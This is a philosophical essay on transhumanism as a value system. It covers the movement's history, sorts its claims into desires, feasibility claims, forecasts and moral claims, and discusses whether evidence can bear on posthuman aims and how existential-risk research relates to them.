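# Transhumanism as a value system and its place in existential-risk research

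## What transhumanism and existential-risk research each claim

Transhumanism is the view that technology can and should fundamentally improve the human condition. Its adherents hope to slow or stop ageing, raise human intelligence, make people happier and give them more control over their bodies and minds. Existential-risk research is a younger field that studies how humanity might die out or permanently lose its prospects, and what could prevent that. Several of the people who set up the field in the early 2000s were transhumanists, and they worried about extinction partly because it would prevent the future they hoped for. How far the field still depends on their values is disputed.

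### Where transhumanism came from

Julian Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, popularized the word "transhumanism". According to Dunér (2025) in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, Huxley sketched the idea in February 1951 as a new religion for the future, used the sketch in a public lecture that year and published it in a book of essays in 1957. He may have borrowed the term. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) reports a conjecture that he had come across it in a 1940 text by the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall.

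In *Transhumanism* (1957), Huxley compares humanity to a managing director of evolution who never applied for the job and cannot refuse it. He wrote that the species "can, if it wishes, transcend itself" and proposed "transhumanism" as a name for this belief. The means he had in mind were mostly education, better social surroundings and techniques of spiritual development. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, finds it striking that the essay omits space travel and reproductive technology, which Huxley and his circle speculated about elsewhere.

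The present movement took shape in California in the late 1980s. Max More, a philosopher who had moved there from Britain, started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988, and the two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" as an informal opposite of entropy, meaning a system's intelligence, vitality and capacity to improve. In a 1990 essay, More used "transhumanism" for philosophies of life that seek to use science and technology to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. He later argued in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that Huxley never developed his idea into a philosophical position and that the movement coined the word independently. Dunér gives Huxley more credit, as one of those who shaped both the way of thinking and the name.

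In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to unite scattered groups across the political spectrum and to get the subject taken seriously in universities. Its handbook, *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003), leaves the decision to change one's body or mind to the individual. This departs from the view of Huxley, who was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 and saw improvement as a task for the whole species.

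The aims vary little from one text to the next. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) lists much longer and healthier lives, better memory and intellect, richer emotions, a greater sense of well-being, and more control over one's own life. Someone who went far enough in any of these directions would become posthuman, meaning that they would have at least one capacity far beyond what any present human can reach. Some of the means, such as mood-altering drugs, already exist. Others are hypothetical, including molecular nanotechnology (machinery that would build objects to atomic specification) and uploading, which would reproduce the workings of a particular brain on a computer. Many transhumanists also favour cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

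Transhumanists want different futures. Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish all suffering, including that of animals. More's extropians stressed markets and individual liberty, while the democratic transhumanists associated with the sociologist James Hughes care more about equality and solidarity.

### Four kinds of statement

According to Bostrom's FAQ, transhumanism "affirms the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition". Under this definition, a transhumanist must believe that such improvement is both possible and desirable. This excludes someone who thinks medicine will conquer ageing but dreads the result, and someone who longs for that result but thinks it hopeless. The definition includes no prediction that the improvement will happen, and More says explicitly that transhumanists believe progress is possible and desirable without believing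 it is inevitable.

Transhumanist writing mixes wishes, predictions and demands, often on the same page. The table below sorts its claims into four kinds. The right-hand column draws on the FAQ, where "superintelligence" means an intellect that far surpasses the human one.

| Kind of statement | In plain words | In the FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | "I want not to age." | Transhumanists "want to do, learn, and experience more". |
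| Feasibility claim | "Medicine can stop ageing." | People today can foresee "the possibility of eventually abolishing aging". |
| Forecast | "Medicine will stop ageing by a given date." | Most transhumanists expect both superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology in less than a hundred years. |
| Moral claim | "Society ought to pursue this." | Technological development in at least some fields should go ahead "with maximal speed". |

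A desire commits only the person who has it. People may not want what they say they want, but a desire doesn't describe the world, so it can't be false. A moral claim also covers what other people should do with their laws and research budgets.

Feasibility claims and forecasts both describe the world, but forecasts claim more. A forecast that medicine will stop ageing by 2100 assumes that medicine can stop ageing, so a proof that this is impossible would refute every such forecast. If the date passes without success, the feasibility claim could still be true, though perhaps less credible than before. Dated forecasts are the easiest part of the programme to check because they fail if the date is missed. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, quotes a very clear one from 1993, in which the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that humanity would have the technological means to create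 superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The FAQ also makes a much looser prediction that, provided that civilisation continues to prosper, it is "almost inevitable" that people will sooner or later have the option of becoming posthuman. This prediction has no deadline, so the passage of time alone cannot refute it.

The abstract of Bostrom's history states that transhumanism "does not depend on the feasibility of such radical technologies" as superintelligence, nanotechnology and uploading. The FAQ makes a similar point about partial success. If medicine cannot cure every disease, it will still cure many, and if nobody can revive a frozen body, surgeons may at least learn to store organs for transplant. This makes the programme hard to refute as a whole, but the modest version that would remain if the radical technologies failed is hard to tell apart from ordinary medicine, which has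 many supporters who would never call themselves transhumanists.

One argument in the FAQ shows why the sorting matters. The FAQ argues that because about 150,000 people die every day, a week's delay in life extension and the technologies behind it causes a million avoidable premature deaths, so work on them should go as fast as possible. The daily figure is an ordinary statistic, and the weekly total is a little over a million. But the million counts as avoidable only if the treatments would have prevented practically all of those deaths, including deaths from accidents, violence and infections in the young. The argument also assumes that a week's delay in research delays treatment by a week for patients everywhere, although the FAQ predicts that universal access will come later than first availability. These assumptions are feasibility claims and forecasts, and evidence could overturn them.

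Even if all these claims hold, the conclusion about speed still requires a moral premise. The FAQ provides one just beforehand: people are not disposable, and saving the lives of those who want to live is ethically important. Even that premise may be too weak, because haste also has drawbacks, which we have to weigh against the lives it could save.

### Hume on "is" and "ought"

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic account of this step from facts to duties in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He remarked that the moral writers he had read would begin with arguments for the existence of God or observations about human affairs, using "is" and "is not". Then, to his surprise, every sentence contained an "ought" or an "ought not". Readers hardly notice the change, but Hume thought it was very important. Because "ought" expresses a new relation, he argued,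 a writer who introduces it must explain how it could follow from statements of an entirely different sort, an inference that seemed to him "altogether inconceivable".

Scholars still argue about exactly what he meant, but the passage is usually read as stating a rule of inference that purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion. The wider contrast between what is the case and what is good or worth wanting is called the fact–value distinction. Both allow facts in moral arguments. If people ought to relieve suffering and a certain drug relieves it, there is a reason to supply the drug, and trials can test whether the drug works. The rule only requires at least one moral premise, which the trials cannot supply.

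Transhumanists rely on something close to this rule when they answer critics who call life extension unnatural. They point out in the FAQ that starvation and polio are natural, so whether something is natural does not settle whether it is good. This is a sound reply to that objection, but the rule applies equally to transhumanists' own arguments. Neither the fact that medicine can stop ageing nor the fact that many people would like to live longer establishes that anyone should fund the work.

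Huxley's essay moves from "is" to "ought", the transition that surprised Hume. Huxley wrote that humanity is "in point of fact" determining the future direction of evolution on earth, whether it wants to or not. A few pages later he wrote of a "cosmic duty" to realise human capacities and advance the species. Biology may support the claim about evolution, but the duty does not follow without a further premise, roughly that the fuller realisation of human possibilities is good, and Huxley did not get that premise from biology. He did state some of his values openly as new premises, for instance that beauty is indispensable and ugly towns are therefore immoral.

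### Research on existential risk

The FAQ's loose forecast depended on civilisation continuing to prosper, and transhumanists were early to take that condition seriously. Bostrom wrote in *Transhumanist Values* that "Transhumanism does not entail technological optimism", because the technologies that might extend life could also cause enormous harm, up to the extinction of intelligent life. On this view, the whole project depends on safety, because humanity cannot enhance itself if it goes extinct.

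Others had voiced similar worries before them. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Ten years later Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. But such warnings mostly dealt with one danger at a time. SJ Beard and Emile Torres, in the history that opens *An Anthology of Global Risk* (ed. Beard and Hobson, 2024), date the unified field to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom treated the threats to humanity's future as a single subject.

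Beard and Torres describe the field's first group as small and explicitly transhumanist. Its members included Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. From the late 2000s the field attracted effective altruists, who try to work out how a person can do the most good. Since the late 2010s it has also attracted people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, many of whom have no interest in transhumanism and some of whom are hostile to it.

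Existential-risk researchers use three terms that are easy to confuse. Extinction risk is the risk that no members of *Homo sapiens* survive. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of a very large loss of life worldwide, which writers often set at a tenth of humanity, whether or not recovery follows. Existential risk, in Bostrom's usage, is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for desirable future development.

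A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity and left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe, but not an extinction or, in Bostrom's sense, an existential catastrophe. If civilisation permanently stopped developing far short of what it could have become, that could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died of it.

Researchers can count deaths and survivors, at least in principle, but to recognise a loss of potential for *desirable* development they must have some idea of which futures are worth having. A transhumanist might see a permanent halt to human enhancement as a disaster, while someone content with an ordinary lifespan might think it sensible. They could disagree about whether it was a catastrophe even if they agreed on every fact about what would happen.

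Two questions remain. What can evidence settle about the transhumanist aims, given that it bears so differently on desires, feasibility claims, forecasts and moral claims? And does research on the risks to humanity depend on those aims, or can people who don't want to become posthuman do it just as well?

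## The view that transhumanist aims are desires, which evidence cannot refute

Someone who wants not to grow old has not predicted anything. A defender of transhumanism can therefore hold that its central aims are safe from refutation, however badly its forecasts turn out. The argument runs like this:

1. A belief should match the world. A desire works the other way round: the person who has it wants the world to match it.
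2. Evidence refutes a belief by showing that the world is not as the belief represents it.
3. A desire does not represent the world as being any particular way, so evidence cannot refute it like this.
4. The central aims of transhumanism, such as not ageing, are desires.
5. So a failed forecast or a missing technology shows that an aim is unmet. It does not show that the aim is mistaken.

### The shopping list and the passions

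Philosophers call the contrast between beliefs and desires a difference in direction of fit. The best-known illustration comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes it at length. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might be identical. If butter is on the man's list but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he cannot correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word corrects it.

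In Anscombe's example of a shopper followed by a detective, the shopper's list expresses an intention, and the detective's notes of what he buys work like beliefs. Philosophers have since extended the contrast to desires, which can go unmet without anyone being mistaken. Someone who wants sunshine on a rainy day has nothing to correct. The same goes for a transhumanist who wanted to be free of ageing by 2020, though anyone who predicted it has a false belief to give up.

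David Hume had reached a similar view two centuries earlier. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the second book of the *Treatise*, he calls a passion "an original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything. Only copies can agree or disagree with an original, so a passion cannot be true or false. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". People can use it to learn which causes have which effects, and so how to get what they already want, but it cannot make them want anything. On this view, biological findings can help people who want to live longer, but cannot give anyone that desire.

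Hume went further than the argument needs when he claimed that anger refers to an object no more than thirst does. This is hard to accept, since people are usually angry about something. The shopping list avoids the problem because it is about butter but isn't a record that could be false.

The history of life extension fits the argument well. Green writes in *Radical Life Extension* that the idea appears in the epic of Gilgamesh, Genesis, Taoism and alchemy, and that science has lengthened lives but not radically. Every elixir failed, which refuted people's beliefs about the elixirs without showing that those who drank them were wrong to want more life.

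### Who has made the argument

Several transhumanists have defended parts of this argument. In 2009 Max More replied to the philosopher Don Ihde, who had accused transhumanists of worshipping an "idol of prediction". More wrote in Metanexus' *H+* that transhumanism is about "trying to shape fundamentally better futures, not predicting specific futures". This separates the aims from the forecasts, but More did not claim that evidence is irrelevant to the aims. He defended forecasting as a way to prepare for a range of possible futures, and he used "technofantasy" for technology imagined without regard for the laws of physics. By that standard, evidence from physics could show that a transhumanist project is a fantasy.

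A discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many participants are transhumanists, puts more emphasis on evidence. It concerned whether belief in the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and transforms the world, is a religion. The first post in *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)* recommends asking whether the hypothesis is plausible rather than whether it resembles religious ones, which treats it as a belief. But one commenter wrote that most transhumanists do not necessarily believe in living forever and "just want to live for a very long time". Another commenter's plans suggest that a person can want something badly without expecting to get it. This commenter had arranged to be frozen after death despite thinking it unlikely to work, reasoning that the possible benefit was high enough and the cost tolerable enough to justify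 it even at, say, a 5% chance.

The sociologist James Hughes comes closest to Hume. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) argues that judgements in favour of progress and judgements in favour of tradition both stem from "pre-rational premises", and that transhumanists should defend their first principles as existential choices. He cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients who could not make decisions after brain damage cut the link between emotion and decision-making, and concludes that reason cannot generate its own commands. The studies suggest the narrower point that people need emotion to decide, which is compatible with reasoned criticism of what they decide to pursue.

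Surveys of World Transhumanist Association members also provide some evidence on whether transhumanism consists mainly of desires and values. The association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005 and received more than 1,100 responses. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) lists the ten statements that drew the most agreement, none of which mentions a date. Eight express values, rights or personal choices. For example, 92% thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, 80% thought it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years, and 78% would consider uploading if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person. The other two are general expectations that openness to new technology works better than bans and that progress will come from human effort, not divine help.

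This is decent evidence that values unite the movement, but weak evidence that members make no forecasts, because a list of the most popular statements leaves out predictions whose timing members disagree about. According to the association's FAQ, most members did make a forecast about superintelligence.

### Yudkowsky's case for benevolence without an exception

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more ambitious case in *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*, a June 2007 essay whose central passage appears in Fight Aging!'s *The Simple Answer is the Right Answer*. He starts by asking whether you should pull an unconscious six-year-old off a railway line, and whether you should cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating disease. Nearly everyone answers yes, and the obvious reason is that life and health are good while death and sickness are bad.

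That reason does not depend on age. It applies equally to a 95-year-old dying of old age and a 120-year-old starting to feel slightly unwell, provided medicine can help them. Someone who thinks it good to save a life at 20 or 60 but bad to extend one at 150 must believe that the rule "flips polarity" somewhere in between. Yudkowsky asks at what age it flips, and why. Only the opponent of transhumanism has to defend an age limit. In this sense transhumanism is the simpler view, because it is ordinary humanism with an exception removed.

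Yudkowsky reasons the same way about tools and intelligence. In his view, it makes no moral difference whether the rescuer uses a stretcher, penicillin or a technology not yet invented. He also thinks that if it is good to protect a nine-year-old boy from lead that would lower his IQ from 120 to 110, it would be good to raise his sister's from 110 to 120 if this had no side effects. This comparison is close to what Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord call the reversal test.

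Evidence cannot refute the view because it is conditional. Yudkowsky leaves the physical limits on lifespan entirely to experiment. He argues that the moral question is only whether a healthy life of a given length would be desirable if it were possible, and he answers yes for every length. Living 200 healthy years could still be desirable even if biologists proved that nobody can live past 130.

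Yudkowsky had professional bioethicists in mind as his opponents. Galef (2010) quotes one of them, William Hurlbut of the US President's Council on Bioethics, who in a 2007 debate with the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey called a preoccupation with anti-ageing technologies "somewhat spiritually immature and unmanly" and suggested that there is something profound about ageing and death. Hurlbut doesn't give an age at which the rule should reverse, but he does reject the idea that more healthy life is all that matters. Yudkowsky's easy cases cannot settle that disagreement, since both sides would rescue the child.

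A better reply is that the value of extra life could shrink with age without ever turning negative. Many people think that death at 20 is a greater loss than death at 95, because the younger person has had less. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's conclusion, which requires only that more healthy life is always worth something. But that conclusion doesn't settle how much a health service should spend on the 95-year-old when the same money could save the 20-year-old. He also considers patients one at a time. If hardly anyone died, there might be crowding, or rulers who never left office, and how serious these problems would be is partly a question of fact.

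Yudkowsky argues that saving people is good, which is a moral claim and not just a statement of what he wants. Hume, however, counted both benevolence and the love of life among the "calm" passions, which people easily mistake for reason because they cause so little disturbance. If Hume is right, the essay's easy answers feel obvious because almost everyone shares the feelings behind them. The essay would then persuade most readers but do little to persuade someone who feels differently about old age.

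### Ending ageing as a desire, a possibility, a forecast and a duty

Suppose a laboratory develops a drug that lets mice live 50% longer in good health. The result bears very differently on the four kinds of statement transhumanists make about ageing.

Evidence cannot make the desire "I want not to age" true or false, but it might well change how many people have it. *Not Very Anti-Death* (2012), a blog essay, describes how people who expect no afterlife learn to accept death as inevitable, and asks whether they should stop accepting it if technology makes death optional. Resignation, like hope, can depend on what people think is possible, so a mouse study of ageing could weaken it.

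The result bears directly on the feasibility claim, "Medicine can stop ageing", and would add to existing evidence. Fight Aging!'s *The Dublin Longevity Declaration* reports that researchers have found hundreds of ways to extend lifespan and healthy life in animals, and that early human studies suggest a person's "biological age" can be changed. The declaration is advocacy. Its findings also fall well short of the claim, because slowing ageing is not the same as stopping it and what works in mice often fails in people. Biological age is an estimate from bodily markers, so a lower reading does not establish that the patient will live longer. Evidence could also count strongly against the claim, for example if researchers repaired every known kind of age-related damage in old mice and the animals still declined at the usual rate.

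A forecast such as "Medicine will stop ageing by 2050" also depends on how fast people can test and deliver a drug. A trial that waited to see whether 60-year-olds lived to 110 would take fifty years, so even if the drug worked, 2050 could pass before anyone was sure. This is one reason to judge the record of transhumanist forecasts separately from the prospects of the technology.

The mouse study alone cannot establish the moral claim that society ought to pursue the end of ageing. But many people already accept that society should fund treatments that prevent a lot of suffering at a reasonable cost. For them, trials would supply the missing facts about benefits, side effects and price. If the drug mainly added years of dementia in humans, they would no longer conclude that society should fund it, though they would still accept the principle.

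### Desires that rest on false suppositions

Hume himself allowed that a passion can be called unreasonable if it rests on a false supposition or leads someone to choose means that cannot achieve the end. In his example, he wants a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and his longing stops when someone convinces him that it doesn't.

Much of what transhumanists want depends on factual assumptions. *Is death bad?* (2018) supports letting people postpone death, perhaps indefinitely, but rejects the fate of the Cumaean Sibyl, to whom Apollo granted long life without lasting youth and who shrivelled until only her voice remained. This position assumes that the extra years would be healthy. De Grey, in Cato Unbound's *Old People Are People Too* (2007), calls it biomedically absurd to imagine postponing death without postponing ageing, since frail people are always at risk. If he is right,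 the assumption is sound, but that has to be shown by biological evidence. He also lists different motives for postponing ageing, including living longer, letting others live longer, and avoiding disease and dependency in later life. Someone who wanted only to avoid disease and dependency would lose interest in a treatment that prolonged dependency.

Anscombe also left room for this kind of criticism. According to Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable*, she held that a person must see a thing "under the aspect of some good" to want it, and that the thing may turn out to lack the feature that made it seem good. The LessWrong commenter with the cryonics contract illustrates the other kind of error. The contract may be a sensible gamble at a 5% chance of success. But if evidence showed that freezing destroys everything that made up the person, paying for it would be choosing useless means, even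 if the wish to survive were as strong as ever.

Hume answers that in such cases the judgement, not the passion, is properly speaking unreasonable. The man who gives up the fruit still likes pleasant tastes. This seems right, but it limits the argument to what people want for its own sake. Most people who want uploading, cryonics or nanotechnology want them for what they would bring, and some want a longer life for the same reason. Evidence can give them grounds to drop any of these aims.

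Philosophers also disagree about whether evidence can refute a desire for something wanted for its own sake. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects the answer he gave in a book thirty years earlier and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Among transhumanists, Bostrom has used David Lewis's theory that a person values whatever they would want to want if they were ideally acquainted with it. On this theory, experience could correct even basic aims.

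### From wanting to "ought"

A desire, such as a wish for a yacht, can be beyond criticism and still give nobody else a reason to act. Transhumanists usually ask for more than acknowledgement of their wishes. They appeal to rights and duties, which make demands on other people. De Grey claims in his essay that fighting ageing is a duty, and Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduced the debate on the essay, asks whether people have a duty to pursue radical life extension or a duty to reconcile themselves to finitude. In the World Transhumanist Association's survey, the statement with the most support, at 95%, was that people have a right to use technology to extend their capacities and improve their control over their lives.

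A modest version of transhumanism needs little support beyond the desire for enhancement. If adults may do as they like with their own bodies so long as they harm nobody, then anyone who would forbid an enhancement that an adult wants has to justify forbidding it. That principle is a moral premise, though a widely shared one. It supports letting people take a drug, but it gives taxpayers no reason to pay for the drug's development.

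De Grey argues from consistency. In an essay excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey in JET*, he points out that people already accept a duty to combat other causes of debilitation and death, and argues that nothing about ageing exempts it. Yudkowsky's reasoning is much the same, and both arguments are strong in that anyone who accepts the existing duty has to explain why ageing is an exception. Hughes prefers de Grey's appeal to a gut feeling that sickness, ageing and death are repugnant, though this appeal persuades only people who share the feeling. De Grey was responding to Leon Kass, the chairman of Hurlbut's council, by using Kass's own argument that there can be wisdom in repugnance against him.

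In comments on the website of The New Atlantis, a critic objected to Hughes's talk of existential choices, writing that values without any grounding amount to "will to power", or imposing one's preferences on others. Hughes answered in one comment that a person can be committed to progress and reason without believing in moral absolutes. In another, he argued that Enlightenment values underpin the kind of society that produces the most happiness, wisdom and peace. This second answer gives other people a reason to care, because most of them want happiness and peace. But it also makes his case depend on evidence, because whether a certain kind of society makes people happier is a factual question.

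### Desires as cover for factual claims

People can also misuse the argument. Suppose someone announces that medicine will soon end ageing and, when challenged, replies that they only want to live longer. They have swapped a claim that evidence could refute for one that it could not. The LessWrong commenter similarly switched within one sentence from what transhumanists believe to what they want, though the commenter then invited critics to discuss the evidence. More's reply to Ihde shows a subtler problem. He denied that transhumanism is about predicting specific futures, yet wrote that the forecasts of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had "turned out rather well so far". Anyone who counts successful forecasts in favour of transhumanism should also count failed ones against it.

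An argument can be sound even if someone can misuse it, and transhumanists have often kept their desires separate from their factual claims. Yudkowsky, for example, leaves the question of physical limits to experiment. In *Transhumanist Faith*, Cannon (2007) describes transhumanism as prescriptive, unlike purely descriptive science, because it promotes a particular kind of future. He still agrees that what matters is whether it will deliver that future.

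Transhumanism also involves a belief about technology, which makes it difficult to treat the whole of it as desire. *Is Transhumanism A Religion?* (Messerly, 2018) observes that transhumanists want some of the same things as religious believers, such as unlimited life and bliss, but rely on science and technology to get them. People wanted to escape death long before the transhumanist movement existed. Transhumanists differ from others with the same wish largely in believing that technology can grant it, and the movement's own definition requires this belief. Someone who lost it completely might still want not to age, but would no longer count as a transhumanist.

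## The view that evidence bears on the aims themselves

People can be wrong about what is good for them, even though a desire cannot be false. Someone who has never learned to read may see no point in novels, and someone who longs for fame may be miserable once they have it. If people can be wrong in this way about the value of becoming posthuman, evidence could count for or against that aim, as well as against the forecasts that surround it. Bostrom defends a view like this in *Transhumanist Values*.

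### Bostrom's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. The lives open to human beings are a tiny part of the lives that are physically possible.
2. Some of the lives outside that part may be extremely good.
3. Your values are whatever you would want to want, given perfect acquaintance with it and the clearest possible thinking about it.
4. So some posthuman goods may already be values for you, even if you do not want them now.
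5. So there is reason to develop the means of reaching those lives and finding out what they are like.

For the first step, Bostrom compares humans with chimpanzees, which lack the brainpower to understand what it is like to be human. Humans may be equally unable to understand what it would be like to be posthuman. Some human limits are easy to see. A lifespan of seventy or eighty years may be too short for a city planner to finish one major project, and nobody can read and remember every book in the Library of Congress.

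The second step is a conjecture. Bostrom asks what Beethoven or Goethe might have become if they were still alive and vigorous. He admits that they might have turned into "rigid old grumps" who talked only about their youth. But they might also have matured in ways we can barely imagine, and he thinks this possibility is serious enough to investigate. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) adds an analogy. A sage from a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and reasons that so much land probably contains great riches.

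The analogy makes it plausible that good posthuman lives are possible. But a large space of possible lives probably contains terrible ones too, as Bostrom accepts. The sage had also seen the land, whereas nobody has seen a posthuman life. The size of the space is therefore a reason to explore it, but only a weak reason to expect any particular route to lead to good lives.

The third step comes from the American philosopher David Lewis. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Bostrom's version refers to wanting to want because people sometimes have desires they would rather not have, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes they didn't. Lewis called the theory subjective because it explains value in terms of people's attitudes. But people can still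 be wrong about their own values, since they may not know how they would respond under ideal conditions.

This lets Bostrom answer the natural complaint that transhumanism asks people to give up their own values for those of some strange successor. He replies that posthuman values may be values we already hold but do not yet clearly understand.

### What would make the claim true

Suppose someone tells Anna, who has ordinary hearing, that a posthuman form of music would be good for her. On Lewis's theory, this is true if Anna would want to want the music once she knew it fully and thought clearly about it. The claim describes how Anna would respond, so, like a belief and unlike her present desires, it has to match the facts.

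Nobody can yet test whether we would value posthuman music if we were fully acquainted with it, because full acquaintance might require hearing and memory that no human has. Bostrom compares us to children who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. The comparison is helpful, but adults can confirm that most children will come to value romantic love, while there are no posthumans to report on posthuman music.

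A further difficulty arises even in principle. Suppose engineers rebuild Anna's hearing and memory, and she then loves the music. She may have discovered something that would always have suited her, or the rebuilding may have given her a new taste, in which case the music was not a value for her beforehand. Lewis's definition allows different answers about which conditions are ideal. Bostrom needs an answer that counts new capacities as a way of getting to know a thing, but does not count every alteration that makes people like it.

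Bostrom proposes careful, incremental exploration. People would enhance themselves a little, see how they liked it, and decide whether to go further. They could also learn from one another's experiences and from works of imagination. Bostrom thinks people may not know in advance which parts of themselves they are willing to give up, and this method would help them find out.

This is a sensible way to investigate, but a person might be pleased with each of twenty steps and still end up with a life that their original self would have rejected with good reason. It is also slow, because someone has to reach 170 before anyone can learn whether people still enjoy life at that age. That is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's argument, in the same essay, that daily deaths make speed urgent. He doesn't explain how much care to trade for speed.

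### Whether an unknown good can be a reason

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (*Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, 2019), Vaccari argues that transhumanists have not shown that posthuman life would be better. People can endorse something for reasons only if they can understand those reasons. If posthuman goods are beyond human understanding, they are unknown and so cannot be reasons. Vaccari cites the philosopher Nicholas Agar's comparison of Bostrom to someone willing to buy a house without seeing it.

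Vaccari also thinks the benefit is impossible to calculate. A posthuman future would result from countless choices by people with different values, so it is unclear what its supporters are endorsing. Greater capacities also do not guarantee better lives. Vaccari borrows the example of Cynthia, who has unusual empathy and could have been a kind social worker, but instead uses her empathy to sell non-existent properties to retired people.

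Bostrom has a good answer to the last point. He claims only that greater capacities would normally make a life better, as health and money do, although a rich person may be murdered for their money. He is also talking about how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Cynthia's empathy was bad for her victims, but that doesn't mean it was bad for her.

The point about unknowns is harder to answer. People have reasons to investigate what they don't understand, and scientists run experiments because they don't know the result. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, observe that nobody can rigorously calculate the long-term effects of a marriage or a major social reform, yet some of these decisions are wiser than others. But people who marry know a good deal about marriage, and nobody knows nearly as much about posthuman lives. Such lives might bring unimaginable good or unimaginable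 harm, and ignorance gives no grounds for thinking the good is more likely. The possibility of great goods therefore supports small, reversible experiments much better than it supports a commitment to become posthuman.

Part of Vaccari's criticism is mistaken. Lewis's theory requires only that people like us would want posthuman experiences under the right conditions. Vaccari instead treats Bostrom's use of Lewis as an appeal to "absolute" values and agrees with Agar that Bostrom needs to show that these experiences are objectively better than human ones.

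Vaccari concludes that people should judge enhancements case by case, which in practice is close to incremental exploration. The remaining disagreement, over whether posthumanity should serve as a goal, would make little difference to most early steps. A treatment that improves memory is worth having if the improvement justifies the cost and side effects, whatever the treatment might lead to later.

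### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes the standards by which they judge it. She asks which preferences should guide the choice to have such an experience: "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?" In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) applies her account to radical enhancement.

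This is a problem for Bostrom's method because the method relies on what people say after each step. If a drug's only effect were to make people delighted that they took it, everyone who took it would recommend it, but their recommendations would be worthless as evidence. Enhanced people's praise for their enhancements could be like this, at least in part.

Blackford replies that people often make transformative choices, such as having children, joining the army or training as doctors, knowing that their values will change. They can do so reasonably because their present values already include some openness to change. This is a good reply to the claim that transformative choices are always irrational, but Blackford accepts that radical enhancement is different in one respect. A medical student can watch and question doctors, while the first radically enhanced people would have nobody to learn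 from. He therefore recommends trying moderate enhancements first, with time to take stock after each.

Going slowly reduces ignorance more than it corrects for biased testimony. To correct for that bias, researchers would need something better than a satisfaction survey. They could check whether enhanced people still remember and understand what they used to care about, and whether they can give reasons for their new view that unenhanced people find convincing. If someone has lost all interest in old friends and cannot say why, their testimony is unreliable even if they are content.

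Agar accepts moderate enhancement, to levels within or close to what humans can now reach, but rejects anything that would greatly exceed them. His examples of present limits include Albert Einstein's intellect and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. He argues that some experiences and ways of living have value for one species but may have none for another. Radical enhancement might therefore give people more of some things they value at the expense of others. For instance, people with extremely long lives might lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love.

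According to Blackford, Agar thinks that people who fully understood what radical enhancement involves would prefer to stay much as they are. This is a rival answer to Bostrom's question of what people would want if they were fully informed, and nobody can yet find out which answer is right.

Blackford doubts that humans share enough values to settle the matter, and suggests that chafing at human limits may itself be a widespread human trait. Bostrom replies that someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg may still enjoy folk songs, and that someone who finds old challenges too easy can take on harder ones. This is more convincing for music and puzzles than for relationships, because someone who thought a hundred times faster than their friends might well struggle to enjoy talking with them.

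### Tedium and survival

The best-known argument that endless life would be bad is the philosopher Bernard Williams's 1973 claim that an immortal person would eventually become unbearably bored. Blackford reports several replies. Martha Nussbaum suggests that the argument may reflect Williams's temperament. Richard Momeyer answers that the world is too varied for anyone to run out of new experiences, that appetites such as those for food and sex renew themselves, and that the argument must not rely on an unstated assumption that these appetites fade with age.

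Neither side has much evidence about very long lives, but the argument applies much more strongly to immortality than to, say, 150 years of good health. Bostrom also points out that people who could stay healthy indefinitely would not be obliged to. Someone who wanted to stop at 80 could do so. That answers the fear of an endless and unwanted life, provided people really were free to stop.

A different doubt is whether a radically changed person would still be you. Bostrom gives the example of Joe Bloggs, who might think that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. It does not follow that turning into Haydn would be good for Bloggs, because he would have to lose his memories, aims and personality, and so might cease to exist. If the same were true of becoming posthuman, the resulting person's wants would also be no evidence of Bloggs's values, since Lewis's theory concerns what *you*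 would want.

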